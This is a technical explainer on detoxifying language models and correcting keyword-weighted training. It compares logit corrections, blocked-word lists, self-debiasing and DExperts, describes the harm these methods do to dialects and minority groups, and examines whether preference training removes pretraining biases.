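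Words split into several tokens are easy to correct if the weights came from a fixed table of tokens, since each token has a single known weight, but harder if the program weighted whole words. Suppose the tokenizer splits *vermin* into *ver* and *min*, and the program gave both tokens a weight of 5 only when they formed that word. If one in ten uses of *ver* leads to *vermin*, the average weight on *ver* was 1.4. Subtracting $\ln 5$ from the logit for *ver* would make *verdict*, and every other word starting with *ver*, about 72% rarer.

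*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) reports a related side effect of learning one correction per token to improve a model's answers. The procedure made fragments such as *ime* and *reet* less likely because words containing them, such as *time* and *street*, tended to appear in worse answers.

The subtraction also assumes that the model learned the full effect of the weight. If the effect had faded completely, the subtraction would lower a word's probability from the correct 0.02 to 0.004. Bhat and colleagues therefore estimate the shift from the model's own average predictions. On a set of images in 100 classes, correcting for class frequencies provided most of the benefit, raising accuracy from 43.4% to 48.7%, compared with 49.6% when correcting for the measured shift.

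A developer can also run the model over unseen text and adjust each word's correction until the word's average predicted probability equals its frequency in that text. This correction also minimizes the ordinary loss on that text. Rare words need a lot of text, because a word that makes up one token in a million occurs only about 100 times in 100 million tokens, which still leaves an error of roughly 10%. If a matched equal-weight model exists, comparing the two models' average probabilities is more precise.

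Even an accurate subtraction can't remove an association that the model learned only because of the weight. In the earlier small-model example, a weight of 5 led the model to distinguish two groups it would otherwise have treated alike, raising the odds ratio from 1 to 10.2. Subtracting 1.61 brings the hostile word's probabilities back to those in the training text but leaves the odds ratio at 10.2.

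Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the correction out. Building it into the model's last layer makes accidental removal less likely, but a user can still add the 1.61 back. The correction therefore protects ordinary users from unwanted output but does little to prevent deliberate misuse.

### Blocked-word lists

A developer can also stop a model from producing certain words by setting their logits to minus infinity. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) blocked 403 words this way in GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used 1,225 prompts chosen for leading many models to write highly toxic text. Perspective scored the continuations for six attributes, including toxicity, profanity and threats. Blocking the words reduced the share of continuations with a given attribute, averaged over the six, from 39.4% to 27.2%. The share containing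 threats hardly changed (16.2% to 15.4%), presumably because people can make threats in ordinary words.

Blocking a word also shifts its probability to the alternatives, which may be just as bad. Suppose that after "you filthy" a model gives one slur a probability of 0.30 and other insults a combined 0.40. Blocking the slur lowers the chance of an insult only from 0.70 to 0.57, because the other insults become more likely. The model also can no longer quote the slur in a news report. Schick and colleagues point out that the list they used contains harmless entries such as "tied up" and "make me some".

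Words made of several tokens are also hard to block. Blocking the first token of a slur also blocks harmless words that start with the same token. Blocking only the last token avoids this but can leave part of the slur in the text. *Antislop* (2025) describes a method for removing overused phrases from AI writing. The method waits until the whole phrase has appeared, then returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. If the model picks the same token again, the phrase is allowed. A developer blocking slurs would probably want a stricter rule.

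### Asking the model what toxic text looks like

Self-debiasing, the method Schick and colleagues propose, uses the model's own knowledge of toxic language instead of a list. The program makes two predictions for each position. One uses the text so far, $x$. The other puts a sentence in front of it, such as "The following text contains a threat:". Words that become more likely with the added sentence are suspect. If $p(v)$ and $p_{\text{bad}}(v)$ are a word's probabilities in the two predictions, the program multiplies $p(v)$ by

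$$e^{\lambda\,(p(v) - p_{\text{bad}}(v))}$$

whenever $p_{\text{bad}}(v)$ is larger, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Larger values of $\lambda$ make the correction stronger, and the multiplier never goes below 0.01. The table shows the results for GPT2-XL with the same prompts.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Average of six attributes | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
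| None | 61.1% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Further training on non-toxic documents | 51.5% | 32.8% | 18.8 |
| Blocked-word list | 44.5% | 27.2% | Not reported |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Blocked-word list and λ = 10 | 36.5% | 22.2% | Not reported |

Human raters judged continuations of 100 of the prompts and found the six attributes about half as often as Perspective did. The relative improvement was similar, with the raters' average falling from 25.2% to 12.7% at λ = 100. They also rated the corrected text as slightly more fluent, despite the model's higher perplexity.

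Self-debiasing has little effect on rare words because its formula uses the difference between two probabilities rather than their ratio. If the added sentence raises a slur's probability from 0.001 to 0.004, the multiplier at λ = 100 is only 0.74. With a keyword weight of 5, the two probabilities become about 0.005 and 0.020, and the multiplier falls to 0.23. Self-debiasing would then reduce the slur's probability to about 0.0011, compared with 0.0007 in a self-debiased model with equal weights. Self-debiasing could therefore remove much of a keyword weight's effect, although nobody appears to have tested this.

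The method works only as well as the model can recognize toxic text. When Schick and colleagues asked models whether a text had each attribute, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, GPT2-XL was right 72.7% of the time, and an 11-billion-parameter model was right 87.3% of the time. A developer who filters all abuse out of the training text may therefore make the method less effective.

On CrowS-Pairs, self-debiasing brought the overall scores of three masked models 3.3 to 6.7 points closer to the ideal of 50%. The score for sexual orientation got worse in all three, and in the worst case it rose from 67.9% to 77.4%. Schick and colleagues suggest this happened because both sentences in such a pair can be prejudiced. For example, one pair consists of a statement that gay men can't be trusted and the same statement about straight men.

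### Steering with a toxic and a non-toxic model

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two additional models to judge which words are toxic in context. They fine-tuned one on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the human raters had called toxic, and the other on 1.4 million comments that no rater had. If $z^-$ and $z^+$ are the logits of the toxic and non-toxic models, the corrected logits are

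$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the chosen setting, a slur that is ten times less likely in the non-toxic model than in the toxic one becomes about 100 times less likely in the main model. The two extra models were trained on the same kind of comments, so their general style mostly cancels out.

The table gives results for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations of each. A larger model calculated the perplexity, and a higher value suggests less fluent writing. GeDi is an older method that also uses a second, smaller model to adjust the main model's predictions.

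| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Further training on non-toxic web pages | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, toxic model only | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small extra models | 0.118 | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large extra models | 0.128 | 32.4 |

DExperts had the best combination of low toxicity and fluency. Even with extra models trained on only about 650 comments, it brought toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level. It also cut toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111 on a version of GPT-3 for which Liu and colleagues could see only the 100 most likely words at each position. The main drawback is that it has to run three models instead of one.

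This method could handle weights that vary by passage. A developer could train two small models on the same text, one with keyword weights and one with equal weights, and use them as the toxic and non-toxic models with $\alpha = 1$. The difference between them at each position would estimate how much the weights shifted each word in that context. In the TF-IDF example, this correction would lower the group's name by about 1.68 after hostile openings and raise it slightly after ordinary ones. It would work only if the small models can tell the two kinds of opening apart. No one appears to have published a test of this approach.

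### Damage to dialects and minority groups

Methods that learn from toxicity labels also learn the errors in those labels. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 Medium. They measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African-American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the tweets in African-American English. As they strengthened GeDi, one of the four methods, the ratio rose to almost 400. The gap in average loss per token grew from about 1.1 to 6.0.

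A ratio of 400 exaggerates what a user would notice, because strong GeDi settings make perplexity extremely high in general. Human ratings of generated text are easier to interpret. Xu and colleagues had crowd workers compare the detoxified models' continuations with the original's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, but text quality was consistently lower after prompts in African-American English. Raters preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often after those prompts as after white-aligned ones.

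Detoxification also made the model worse at predicting text that mentions minorities. PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal signals away from toxicity, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as *gay* or *Muslim*. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labelled comments. Raters unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments target minorities, which leads to the false alarms described earlier. DExperts probably has the same weakness, since its extra models were trained on the same collection of comments. Subtracting $\ln w$ avoids this problem because it uses no toxicity labels.

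*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found similar damage in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on filtered text. Without filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering increased the loss more for sentences about the women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had a lower loss than those about European Americans before filtering, but their loss increased the most of any ethnic group.

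The same researchers warn that when a filter rejects finished text instead, the loss may not show the damage. If the filter always accepts at least a quarter of the output, the loss on a 100-token text can rise by at most $\ln 4 / 100 = 0.014$ per token, even if the filter flags every mention of women. Developers should also count how often the model mentions each group before and after adding a filter.

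These results are from 2021 and models far smaller than today's chatbots, but more recent models still treat the dialects differently. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of the reward models that developers use in preference training. All 17 were less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred when the text was in African-American English, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

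All 17 models also gave lower scores to answers that a program had translated into the dialect. But on pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 scored the African-American version higher on average, though often only slightly. Awkward translations could therefore partly explain the lower scores.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examined six chatbots with 14 billion to 70 billion parameters. All six were more likely to continue in standard English, even when the preceding text was in African American English. Shifting their internal signals towards African American English as they wrote improved the match with the dialect about twice as much as the best alternative did. Neither study shows that detoxification caused the tendency towards standard English, which could also come from the scarcity of the dialect in training text.

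### Whether preference training removes the effect

Most chatbots go through further training on human preferences, and a developer might hope that this removes whatever the keyword weights did. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the model that this training ideally produces:

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

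Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before preference training, $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the formula multiplies the old probabilities, a keyword weight of 5 in the base model remains a factor of 5 in the tuned one unless the reward offsets it. To offset it fully, the reward for using the word would have to be $1.61/\beta$ lower than for an equal-weight model. An ordinary reward model isn't designed to make that adjustment, since it is trained without information about the weights.

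The reward model may share the base model's leanings, because developers usually build it from a language model. Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The reward models built on Meta's Llama models favoured words about achievement and freedom more strongly, while those built on Google's Gemma models favoured words about love and relationships more strongly. The underlying language models differed in the same way.

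To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs. That many pairs didn't close the gap between these models and one built on Qwen, a Chinese model. Two other reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

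This is good evidence that preferences for certain words can survive a lot of later training, but it isn't evidence about slurs, and the base models differ in far more than the weight on a few words.

Other recent work also suggests that the effects of pretraining persist through post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a chatbot. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared three families of models before and after post-training. Stereotypes stayed in the same places inside the models and kept roughly the same order of strength, though individual stereotypes became somewhat stronger or weaker depending on the family and the type of bias. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained models on different texts about AI, then trained them all on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The models pretrained on favourable accounts of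 AI still behaved better than the baselines. The SLUNG models likewise kept their advantage after instruction tuning.

Preference training can still reduce toxic output, as it did in the 4chan experiment, but the result depends on the examples used. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found no significant change in toxicity over the whole process. Toxicity rose slightly after fine-tuning on preferred answers, some of which were toxic, and fell slightly once training also used the rejected answers.

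A model can retain the ability to produce toxic text even after training has made its output less toxic. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined a model after direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The parameters that promote toxic words had barely changed. Small changes throughout the model kept its internal signals away from those parameters, and the researchers could easily reactivate the toxic behaviour. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) studied four models and disputes that DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of a few toxic neurons, but it also treats the changes as superficial.

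If the weights were fixed, a developer should therefore subtract $\ln w$ before preference training begins, so that the formula starts from corrected probabilities. Including the weighted words in the preference pairs would also help, because the training does little to directly lower the probability of a slur that appears in none of them.

Christian and colleagues also offer a way to check what remains. They fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, then tested which comparison with the original model best recovered those words. If $p$ and $q$ are a word's probabilities in the two models, the best measure was

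$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\ln q - \ln p)$$

A developer could put a keyword-weighted model and an equal-weight model through the same preference training, then compute this score for every word in the vocabulary. The score highlights changes that users are likely to see, but it can miss rare slurs. For example, a weight of 5 can raise one word's probability from 0.02 to 0.093 and a slur's from 0.0001 to 0.0005, but the first change scores 0.087 and the second only 0.0005. For words on the sensitive list, the plain difference $\ln q - \ln p$ is the better check.
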